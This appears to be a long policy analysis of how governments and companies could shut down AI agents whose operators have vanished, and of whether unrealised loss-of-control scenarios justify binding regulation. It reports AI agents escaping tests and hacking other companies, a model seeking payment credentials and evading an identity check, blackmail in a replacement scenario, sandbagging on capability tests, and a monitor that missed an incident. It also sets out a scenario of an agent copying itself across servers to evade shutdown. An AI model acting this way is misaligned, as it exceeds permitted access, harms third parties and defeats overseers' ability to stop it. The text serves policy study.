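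The bill covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar. The computing power used to develop the system must also have cost more than $100 million. The bill probably wouldn't cover an agent that runs a small, freely downloadable model.

The bill's definition of loss of control also fits poorly when an agent's operator has vanished. It requires the system to pursue a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. If someone told an agent to earn money and then disappeared, an agent still earning money two years later may be doing what its operator intended. The Secretary could then act only on another ground, such as unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, or an agent sabotaging a lawful shutdown.

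The bill excludes anything that happens during "structured testing", which might rule out an order in a case like the attack on Hugging Face. The Secretary could argue that the test ended when OpenAI's agents left the controlled environment, but the bill doesn't settle this. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion, so its drafters may not have had such a case in mind.

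### Orders to the deployer

If the deployer still exists, a national authority can tell it to use the system's stop button. Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, the authority evaluates AI systems that present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. If a system breaks the Act's rules, the authority must require the "relevant operator" to correct, withdraw or recall it within a deadline of no more than 15 working days. The term "operator" also covers providers and importers, so the authority can turn to them too.

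If none of them does enough, the authority must itself provisionally restrict or prohibit the system's supply or entry into service in that country, or withdraw or recall it. Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object, or 30 days if the system breaches one of the Act's bans.

An agent that takes 20 actions a minute would take about 600,000 in 15 working days, which is normally three weeks. The authority can set a much shorter deadline, but it still has to complete an evaluation and find a breach first. A coding agent may not be in breach, because it isn't normally high-risk and the postponed requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Article 82 allows action against a dangerous system that complies with the Act, but only if the system is high-risk.

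These measures also depend on somebody carrying them out. If the deployer has vanished and the provider can't disable the agent, a national authority can ban further sales, but the agent keeps running. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that agents blur this division, which could delay intervention.

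### Orders to the host

The company that owns the server an agent runs on can switch the agent off without knowing who started it or who made its model. When the operator has disappeared, that company is therefore the most useful one for a government to order to shut the agent down.

The AI Act's list of operators doesn't include hosts. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance lets authorities have internet companies restrict access to an "online interface" as a last resort, but that power is mainly for websites that offer dangerous products, and a court might not apply it to a program running on a rented machine. National police and courts would therefore have to seize the server or order the host to disconnect it. The Commission has no police force. Under draft rules described in MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*, it could inspect models, their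 weights and the infrastructure that hosts them, but inspection wouldn't shut down a server.

In Britain, *Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let ministers make regulations giving themselves "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres, or AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. According to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, the powers are aimed at a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports that members of the House of Lords have called for similar powers.

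The UK government rejected a call for an AI "kill switch" in September, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack*). It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). This is a good objection to blocking a model that runs abroad, but a much weaker one to switching off an agent in a British data centre, where British officials may be the only ones who can order a shutdown.

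Ministers haven't ruled out every new power. A week before the rejection, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that they were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment, which would help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Those powers would give the government information it would need in an emergency, but the information alone wouldn't stop an agent.

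Colgan and colleagues conclude that if a host refuses to act, neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut off its electricity quickly, and that a court order is the more realistic way to force a shutdown. Cutting the power might not work either. In two recent events, data centres that had lost their grid connection kept running on backup power. Officials would also have to know which building to disconnect. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so it can be done at smaller sites, which are more numerous and harder to spot.

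### Orders to network and payment companies

A government could leave the server running and cut its internet connection. Colgan and colleagues point out that it would have to reach every company that carries the server's traffic, since an agent could continue through a single missed connection. They describe the legal powers for doing so as ill-suited, untested or both. A disconnected agent could still do some local damage, but it couldn't attack anyone else or pay its bills.

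Cutting off an agent's money is slower and less disruptive. An agent that rents its own servers needs a bank account, a card or a cryptocurrency wallet. A court can order a bank to freeze an account, and the issuers of some dollar-linked digital currencies can freeze individual wallets. But an agent that has paid for a server a month in advance can keep running for up to a month after the freeze.

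The US Treasury can act faster by imposing economic sanctions, which let it block property without first going to court, but this power is limited when nobody owns the target. The Treasury had sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. The service ran partly on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain, and its creators had made some of them impossible to change. In 2024, a federal appeals court held in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the unchangeable contracts weren't property, because nobody could own them or stop anyone else from using them. The sanctions statute covers property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, so the Treasury had exceeded its powers. It lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

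*Van Loon* concerns one statute and binds federal courts in only three states, so it does not put ownerless software beyond the law. Tornado Cash's contracts also ran on thousands of computers at once, whereas an agent on a rented server depends on a machine that somebody owns and can switch off. The case matters most for an agent's wallet, because officials who don't know who the operator is will struggle to show that a foreigner has an interest in the money.

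### When the agent runs on strangers' machines

An agent might also run on computers whose owners don't know it is there. US courts have dealt with a similar problem with botnets, which are groups of computers that criminals have secretly infected and control remotely. In 2011, a federal court in Connecticut let the Justice Department replace the servers that controlled the Coreflood botnet. The department's servers then sent infected computers in the US a command to stop running the malicious program. The command worked only until a computer restarted, so officials had to keep sending it. In 2023, the FBI took over the traffic of the Qakbot botnet and sent infected computers a file that uninstalled the program. It had identified more than 700,000 infected computers worldwide.

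Court procedure has become easier too. Since December 2016, US investigators have been able to search damaged computers remotely in five or more judicial districts with one warrant from a single judge, instead of a separate warrant for each district.

These operations worked because the infected computers took instructions from a source that officials could take over and use to send their own. If an agent on a hijacked computer relies on a model hosted by its developer, the developer can cut off its access. But if every hijacked computer has a full copy of the model, there may be no central server to seize. The FBI would have to find each computer and remove its copy separately, while the other copies searched for new machines.

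The warrant rule also fits these cases imperfectly. It applies to investigations of certain computer crimes, which require a person who acted knowingly. If an agent broke into a computer and no human meant it to, a judge might ask whose crime the FBI was investigating. But investigators would rarely know at the start that no human intended the break-in, and a judge would probably let them look for a human culprit. The rule also covers only damaged computers, so it wouldn't help with a server that an agent had rented in the ordinary way.

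### Preparing for an emergency

Companies can act faster than any court if they have prepared. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI has overhauled its response system since the Hugging Face attack and is aiming for "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such procedures would have helped in June, when staff saw an alarm and let the run continue, but they wouldn't affect agents on somebody else's servers. Axios also notes that there is "no single plug to pull" because powerful systems run across many machines.

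Official plans are less advanced. California and Congress produced three proposals for emergency powers within a week in November, none of which is law, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*. The article argues that a legislature can authorise a shutdown in a sentence, but officials also need to know what evidence justifies one, who may order it and whether anyone has tested the procedure.

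*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND, considers what a government could do alone and quickly against an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened catastrophe. The options are a high-altitude nuclear explosion whose electromagnetic pulse disables electronics, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools for fighting the rogue system. A pulse that disabled the agent's servers could also disable hospitals and water pumps, so a plan that began with these options would be useless against anything short of a catastrophe.

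Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would put more effort into prevention. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. An evaluator inside OpenAI might have challenged the decision to let the run continue. But none of the five principles would give the government power to stop a system already running without an operator. Congress also may not adopt them, because they have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

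Any plan also needs help from other countries. Axios reported in September 2026 that the US and China had agreed to talks on advanced AI, and the US announced a channel between them for AI incidents. Amodei welcomes the channel and calls it an incident reporting hotline. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an attack by an ownerless agent for an attack by the other government, but it doesn't oblige either of them to switch anything off.

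Police have stopped software across borders before. In January 2021, forces from eight countries jointly took control of the servers behind the Emotet botnet. In April, a file that German police had prepared removed the program from infected computers. But the operation took months of preparation, and its target stayed in place long enough for police to map it.

### Three days with a vanished operator

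Suppose a hobbyist tells an agent to earn money from web design, gives it a cryptocurrency wallet and a freely downloadable model, and disappears. The agent rents servers in Ohio, Germany and a third country whose police respond slowly to foreign requests. Each server holds a full copy of the agent, costs $50 a day and is paid for a month in advance. If one copy stops responding, the others rent a replacement. To find customers, the agent starts breaking into small firms' websites and charging to repair them.

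| Time | What happens | What runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | A shop in Ohio reports a break-in, and police treat it as ordinary hacking | Information: nobody knows an agent did it |
| Hour 10 | Investigators trace the attack to the Ohio server, but the customer's name is false | Information: there is no operator to question or order |
| Hour 14 | The host saves a copy of the disk and suspends the account voluntarily | Nothing: the Ohio copy stops |
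| Hour 15 | The other two copies rent a server in Texas | Technical means: stopping one copy doesn't stop the rest |
| Hour 24 | The saved disk reveals the other addresses, but the German host wants a German order | Authority: a US warrant has no force in Germany |
| Hour 40 | A German court issues the order, and the German copy stops | Time: the remaining copies have already moved on to a fourth country |
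| Hour 48 | Police in the third country don't reply | Authority: nobody else can compel the host there |
| Hour 60 | A currency issuer freezes the agent's wallet | Technical means: the servers are paid up for weeks |
| Hour 72 | The copy in the third country opens a new wallet and finds a new customer | Information: police have to start tracing again |

The Ohio host's quick response at hour 14 was sensible, but it warned the other copies. Police would have had a better chance if every host had suspended its server at the same moment, as in the Emotet operation. However, if the agent breaks into five firms a day, two weeks of preparation would mean 70 more victims.

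Few of the powers above would have changed this result. No company in the example meets the *AI Kill Switch Act*'s revenue test for this model. The Commission could ask the developer to withdraw the model, but the agent's copies would keep running. The hotline would help only if the third country were China, and even then officials might not use it for vandalised websites. The most useful change would be an agreement between countries that lets police request an emergency suspension directly from a foreign host, with a local judge reviewing it afterwards.

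If the agent had relied on a model on a developer's servers, investigators could have called the developer at hour 10, and every copy would have stopped as soon as the developer closed the account. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own analysis. They say that shutting down an agent is unlikely to work if it can move faster than officials can find it and issue an order.

### Abuse, due process and harm to bystanders

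A power to switch off AI systems is also a power over the people who use them. Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. A minister who can close a data centre in an emergency can also silence a newspaper or an opposition party whose website is hosted there. Vague triggers make this easier. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, concealing any "capability, intention, or action" from a monitoring system is grounds for an order, with no minimum level of harm.

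The bill also gives companies little chance to object before they have to obey. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but has to comply in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can then go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. The bill gives no such rights to customers, even though an order could close a business that depends on the model.

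Acting first and hearing objections later is reasonable when an agent is causing serious harm, but the Coreflood case shows that a judge can be involved from the start. Federal courts can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, and it normally expires within 14 days unless the court extends it. An AI shutdown order could work the same way. If the operator has vanished, nobody will appear to oppose an extension, so the court could appoint a lawyer to argue for the affected users.

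Lawful users would probably suffer most from a poorly targeted order. Anthropic's suspension of two models showed how a restriction on some users can become a shutdown for all. Colgan and colleagues list cutting the power last among their responses because it is the most disruptive and least precise. If 2,000 businesses share a data centre with one rogue agent, suspending the agent's account affects one customer, while cutting the building's power affects 2,001.

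The bill tries to limit this damage. Orders must be proportionate to the incident, and when setting the rules, the Secretary must consider milder measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving users to an earlier version. The company must preserve the weights, so it can restore the model if the order turns out to be a mistake. These safeguards would not compensate a clinic that lost its booking system for three days. Kelly argues that British firms should also rely less on foreign technology, which would leave them less exposed to another government's orders.

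A switch that can stop every copy of a widely used model would be a very attractive target. A hostile government could use it to disable thousands of companies at once, or fake evidence to persuade officials to trigger it. Colgan and colleagues add that a capable AI system might deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) overstates the danger in claiming that a compulsory switch would cause disaster. Requiring two officials from different agencies to approve an order, and practising on systems that can safely go offline, would reduce these risks, but each extra check would give a fast agent more time to copy itself.

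## Can loss-of-control scenarios that have not happened justify binding duties?

Loss-of-control scenarios that have not happened can justify light duties, such as reporting escapes and testing models for dangerous tendencies, because these are worth having even if the worst scenarios are very unlikely. The case for more burdensome duties, such as a general ban on more capable models, depends on probabilities that nobody knows, so the scenarios can't yet justify them.

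### What has happened and what has not

In 2026, AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks and broke into other companies' systems. In all the best-documented cases, somebody could still switch the agents off. No agent is known to have escaped permanently, and none has caused damage on the scale of a national disaster.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, a review of the science by a large international group of experts, uses "loss of control" to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The EU's Code of Practice defines the term more broadly, and *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) applies it to the summer's break-ins, which were less severe. For clarity, this section calls the Report's scenario a lasting loss of control.

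Governments can cite past incidents to justify regulating break-ins by AI agents. A lasting loss of control has not happened, so the case for regulating it usually combines four claims: the harm could be severe and irreversible; there is some evidence that AI systems are acquiring the necessary abilities and tendencies; waiting for proof may mean acting too late; and the burden of the proposed duty is small compared with the harm. The argument doesn't require disaster to be likely, but all four claims have to hold for the particular duty proposed.

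### How severe the harm could be

The Report describes a very wide range of expert opinion. Some researchers think human extinction is plausible. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. The possibility of severe harm is hard to deny, but it does little on its own to justify binding duties, because one can describe a catastrophe for many technologies.

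Severity also depends on where people use the system. The Report names three features: how critical the connected systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. An ownerless agent that breaks into small firms' websites would be a lasting nuisance, but the same agent inside an electricity grid's control system could kill people.

Amodei similarly argues that the risk of building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can inspect it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. The company he runs benefits from the belief that careful firms can build AI safely. But he is right that developers' choices affect the risk, and a duty on developers makes sense only if it can change that risk.

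The claim about irreversibility is stronger, and it is the best reason to treat loss of control differently from ordinary product risks. If a hiring tool discriminates, a court can order compensation and the provider can correct the tool. After a lasting loss of control there would be, by definition, no practical way to regain it, so a government couldn't learn from its first mistake.

### What AI systems can already do

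According to the Report, a lasting loss of control would require an AI system to hide its behaviour, carry out long plans and evade attempts to stop it. It found early signs of these abilities, but not at the level required. It said that agents consistently failed on longer tasks and that models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers.

Part of that assessment is now out of date. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. To publish its malicious software package on the real internet, Claude Mythos 5 needed an email address, and to register one it needed a phone number. It tried to pay for a number by using credentials for payment processors and looking for cryptocurrency. When those attempts failed, it got around the identity check by finding a free disposable email service that the software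 registry had not blocked.

This is still a long way from a model surviving a determined effort to shut it down. The registry soon removed the package, and the model could run only on Anthropic's computers. In one laboratory study in the Report, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights to new servers. But the researchers had given it the opportunity, and nobody was trying to stop it.

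### What laboratory tests show about tendencies

An AI system able to escape control might never try. The best-known test of whether models would act against the people in charge is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Lynch and colleagues. Its blackmail experiment placed 16 models from several developers in a simulated company, where each model learned that the executive planning to replace it was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

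Critics object that the scenario is contrived. The researchers placed a compromising secret beside the plan to replace the model and left it few other ways to protect its goal. A real office would offer more options and distractions, so the 96% is not an estimate of how often an office assistant would blackmail someone.

Another objection is that models might misbehave only because they recognise a test. Lynch and colleagues checked this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. If the objection were right, the second rate would be higher than the first. However, the comparison relies on what the model wrote about its own beliefs, which is weak evidence.

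Anthropic's later replication of the Mythos 5 incident is harder to dismiss as contrived, because it is based on something that happened. The newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in that test but still took severely harmful actions. But each time, they first stated that their environment was simulated, and they were right. They may have been reckless or may have correctly judged that nobody would get hurt.

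In the same investigation, Anthropic found no sign that Claude had goals beyond its assigned task or tried to conceal what it had done in the real incidents, which is somewhat reassuring. A model that pursues a task recklessly has less reason to keep running after the task ends than a model with its own aims. The difference is smaller if the task is impossible, because the task may then never end.

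A good test result isn't proof of safety either. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no sign of misbehaviour this severe, partly because nobody had tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. One of its newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The Report adds that some models score lower on capability tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

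Researchers acknowledge that their methods are unfinished, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists loss-of-control risk assessment as a separate research problem. The evidence shows that, under test conditions, some models will harm people to complete a task or protect a goal. It does not show how often they would do so in ordinary use, or that they would resist shutdown for long.

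### Whether waiting for proof would be too late

Kapoor and Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, think there will be time to react. They expect dangerous behaviour to become visible while it is still fairly harmless, which they call the continuity hypothesis. They say the recent incidents support this, since the agents were far from causing serious harm, hid their traces badly and provoked a fierce public reaction.

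The incidents only partly support the argument that early warnings make heavy regulation unnecessary for now. There were warning signs, but Anthropic found them only because it had kept transcripts and decided to search them, and it found one about seven months late. If regulators hold off for this reason, someone has to make sure that companies look for warning signs and report them.

Legislation is also slow. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as hiring start to apply 40 months after the Act entered into force. The Report says that the length of task an agent can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. If that continued, it would grow roughly fiftyfold in 40 months. The trend may not last, and an agent that can complete longer tasks isn't necessarily harder to stop. But a legislature that waited for a serious loss of control before drafting a law would be regulating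 very different systems by the time the law applied.

Acting early has risks, as waiting does. A law based on today's tests might require a method that researchers abandon a year later. Beginning with duties that produce information is therefore sensible, since they help whether the danger turns out to be large or small.

### The case against rules built on guesses

The sceptics' general position comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They accept that it may transform society but reject the view of it as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent (far more capable than people).

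Kapoor and Narayanan make a more specific case against precautionary rules in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026. They name three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it restricts activity because of harm that people anticipate but haven't observed, it burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal democratic procedures, for example through an emergency declaration. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be.

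Kapoor and Narayanan were responding to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* by the journalist Thompson (2026), who by their account thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify keeping some products off the market. They reply that such restrictions tend to grow. Controlling nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors and decades of diplomacy, and it was possible partly because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and rivals can match the most capable models within months. A government that seriously wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would therefore have to license models, restrict freely downloadable ones and perhaps control what researchers publish.

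History gives them some support. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later gave up most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had lasted, they would have weakened the security of many more people than criminals could have harmed by using encryption. (That last comparison is hard to prove, but the cost of being wrong is clear enough.)

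Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. After early computer worms caused billions of dollars in damage, people improved browsers, automated testing and how they distributed fixes, without restricting access to computers. Better defences for hospitals and power grids would help whether the attacker was a criminal, a foreign government or an AI agent with no owner.

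Rules based on guesses can also target the wrong thing. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) argues that people debate AI as a single object when it has several layers, and raises the question of which layer the risk comes from. This is a fair criticism of training-compute thresholds, which ignore what an agent can access. The same concern underlies evidence-based policy, the view that lawmakers should first establish what causes a harm and which measures reduce it.

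These arguments are much stronger against some duties than others. The May essay is mainly about misuse, where restricting developers burdens a toolmaker for a criminal's choices. When a developer's own agents break out of a test, the developer is directly responsible, so a duty to isolate the test falls on the right party. If a legislature enacts that duty in the ordinary way, it also respects democratic procedure. The duty then has at most one of the three features, and since the 2026 break-ins, the harm it addresses is no longer merely anticipated.

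Developers hold the transcripts and test results that could serve as evidence, and they may lose money by publishing them. If lawmakers wait for this evidence without requiring anyone to disclose it, developers can delay regulation by withholding it.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens argues that AI's gradual effects so far don't prove that it is continuous with earlier technologies. That seems right, but little about policy follows from it. She thinks that because AI is not normal, the West must not slow its defensive capabilities while its adversaries speed up, which shows that someone can take the danger very seriously and still oppose a pause.

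### How the positions have changed since July

The sceptics have made important concessions. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in September that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They also admit they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in fields such as hacking. They now think technical and policy measures are urgently needed. They want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and they favour standards for how AI companies are run.

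They still disagree with many safety researchers about what would help most. They put more weight on control than on alignment, where control means limiting and monitoring agents whatever their tendencies. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but that more capable agents will need better methods.

Other sceptics criticise how people describe the incidents. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, warned a week after OpenAI's disclosure that self-serving hype was steering regulators toward the wrong fixes. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. These sceptics are right to be wary when a company presents its own security failure as a sign that its product is extraordinarily powerful. But a company that exaggerates for commercial reasons may still have found a real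 problem.

Some people inside the companies now want to slow down. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Supporters of the July open letter *Pacing the Frontier* distinguish pacing of this kind from a pause. Daniel Eth, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pausing to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine to it.

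Amodei also wants to slow down, but calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants a much greater slowdown. In July it proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Writing for the group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Since the US lead over China is much shorter than that, he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed, he would resume development as slowly as the US could without losing to China.

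Since July, the two sides have moved closer on whether developers should face binding rules about controlling their own agents. They still disagree sharply on whether governments should hold back AI development, and the unproven scenarios matter most to that question.

### What European and American law would ask

The EU's precautionary principle lets its institutions act against a serious risk before scientists have settled how large it is. The leading case, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), concerned an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. The EU banned this use because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. Pfizer sued, arguing that nobody had proved the danger.

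In 2002 the Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. It held that a preventive measure can't rest on a purely hypothetical risk or on "mere conjecture". But the institutions can act before science has fully demonstrated that a risk is real, as long as the scientific data available at the time adequately support the existence of the risk. The measure must also be proportionate, so a heavy restriction is harder to defend when a lighter one would do.

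A court would probably find enough evidence to uphold duties to report escapes and test models, since it could look at real break-ins and at experiments by several groups. A general ban on training more capable models would be harder to defend, because experts disagree about whether AI systems will ever have the abilities that a lasting loss of control requires, and a court might regard predictions about future models as conjecture. *Pfizer* concerned a threat to human health from a substance already in use, so it is an imperfect guide to either case.

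American law puts more emphasis on costs. Executive Order 12866, from 1993, tells federal agencies to assess the costs and benefits of major rules and, where the law allows, to adopt a rule only if its benefits justify its costs. When an agency can't put a figure on the benefits, White House guidance recommends calculating how large they would have to be to cover the costs, known as a break-even calculation. Congress and state legislatures don't have to apply this cost-benefit test, so California could adopt duties on frontier developers without it. The test is still useful for checking the claim that a duty costs little.

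### The break-even calculation

A duty is worth its cost if

p × H × r > C

where p is the probability of the disaster in a given year, H is the harm it would do, r is the share of the risk that the duty removes, and C is what the duty costs each year.

Suppose a testing duty costs $5 million a year and removes a fifth of the risk of a $1 billion disaster. Then p must exceed

$5 million ÷ (0.2 × $1 billion) = 2.5%

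If the disaster would cost $1 trillion, the threshold falls to 0.0025% a year, or one chance in 40,000. So people who worry about a very large disaster can support a duty even if they think the disaster almost certainly won't happen.

Nobody knows the inputs to this calculation. Two experts might agree that the harm would be $1 trillion and that a duty costing $5 million a year would remove a fifth of the risk. If one puts the yearly probability at 1%, the duty prevents an expected $2 billion of harm a year, 400 times its cost. If the other puts it at 0.001%, the expected benefit falls to $2 million, $3 million less than the duty costs.

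Experience can't settle their disagreement soon. If the yearly probability stayed constant, ten years without a disaster would rule out only probabilities above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out 0.0025% in the same way would take about 120,000 years. Researchers could instead estimate the probability of each step, such as a model escaping, copying itself and evading a search, but multiplying several uncertain estimates gives an even less certain result.

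*At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's list of their main essays, summarises their objection to such estimates as "speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". That objection applies to every number in the formula. The share of risk removed could be close to zero if a duty only produces paperwork, or even negative if it slows careful developers and lets reckless ones overtake them. The cost term includes delays to useful products as well as testers' salaries.

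Very large values of H cause a different problem. If someone values the harm of human extinction at a million trillion dollars, even a tiny probability of it justifies almost any measure. The calculation would support both a worldwide pause to prevent the disaster and a race to build defences before an adversary does, so it can't help a government choose between them.

The formula is more useful for comparing duties than for judging how dangerous AI is. The invented figures below show how fast the required probability rises with the cost.

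| Duty | Yearly cost | Share of risk removed | Probability needed if the harm is $1 billion | Probability needed if the harm is $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report escapes | $1 million | 2% | 5% | 0.005% |
| Test models for dangerous tendencies | $20 million | 10% | 20% | 0.02% |
| License the most capable models | $2 billion | 30% | None is high enough | 0.67% |
| Ban training of more capable models | $500 billion | 60% | None is high enough | 83% |

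The ban removes the most risk, but even for a disaster costing $1 trillion, it makes sense only if the disaster is very likely within the year. A supporter of a pause would reply that $1 trillion is far too low for the end of human control. That may be so, but then the case for the pause depends almost entirely on an estimate of the loss that nobody can check.

### How much evidence each duty needs

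A reporting duty needs the least evidence to justify. Lawmakers only have to show that agents sometimes escape their developers' control and that companies may not disclose it voluntarily. The 2026 incidents establish that agents do escape, and the delays in finding them make non-disclosure a reasonable worry. Reports would also help with the break-even calculation by letting regulators count how often agents escape and how far they get. The duty would be worthwhile even if a lasting loss of control were impossible, since Hugging Face suffered a real break-in.

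Compulsory testing is justified only if there is a plausible way for the harm to happen and the tests can reveal something about it. The laboratory evidence shows a plausible way. The case that tests are informative is weaker, given how much Anthropic's own audits missed, so a law should require developers to test for dangerous tendencies without prescribing the method. It also should not treat a pass as proof of safety, because a developer could then cite a clean result as a reason to relax the limits on what its agents can access.

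Licensing would require a developer to get permission before it trains or releases a model. To justify this requirement, lawmakers need evidence that some models could cause a lasting loss of control, and a way to tell which ones. The Report says it is still difficult to set thresholds for when a model is likely enough to undermine control to warrant mandatory measures. Without such thresholds, an official would have to refuse nearly every application or approve applications based on paperwork alone. The case for licensing would be considerably stronger if independent testers showed that a model could keep itself running despite a serious attempt to stop it.

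A general prohibition needs the strongest evidence, showing that the activity is likely to cause severe and irreversible harm and that no lighter measure would prevent it. Nobody has this evidence now. Lifland would answer that by the time anyone does, it may be too late for a ban to work. This is a serious reply, but it applies to any imagined catastrophe, so a ban still needs some evidence that this one is likely.

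A narrow prohibition might need much less justification. Narayanan, though a sceptic, thinks closed-loop self-improvement is a better target for regulation than computing power or levels of harm. In a closed loop, AI systems would develop their own successors without human involvement. OpenAI, in a post that Narayanan quotes, says this isn't happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. A ban would therefore restrict little now, though it could slow progress considerably if closed loops proved to be the fastest route.

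Such a law would be hard to draft. AI already does much of the work in AI research. Narayanan wants people to be able to understand what is happening and intervene at enough points in the process, but he doesn't think they need to supervise every task. The law would have to specify those points, for example by requiring a person to approve each new training run, and require that the person has enough time and information to refuse.
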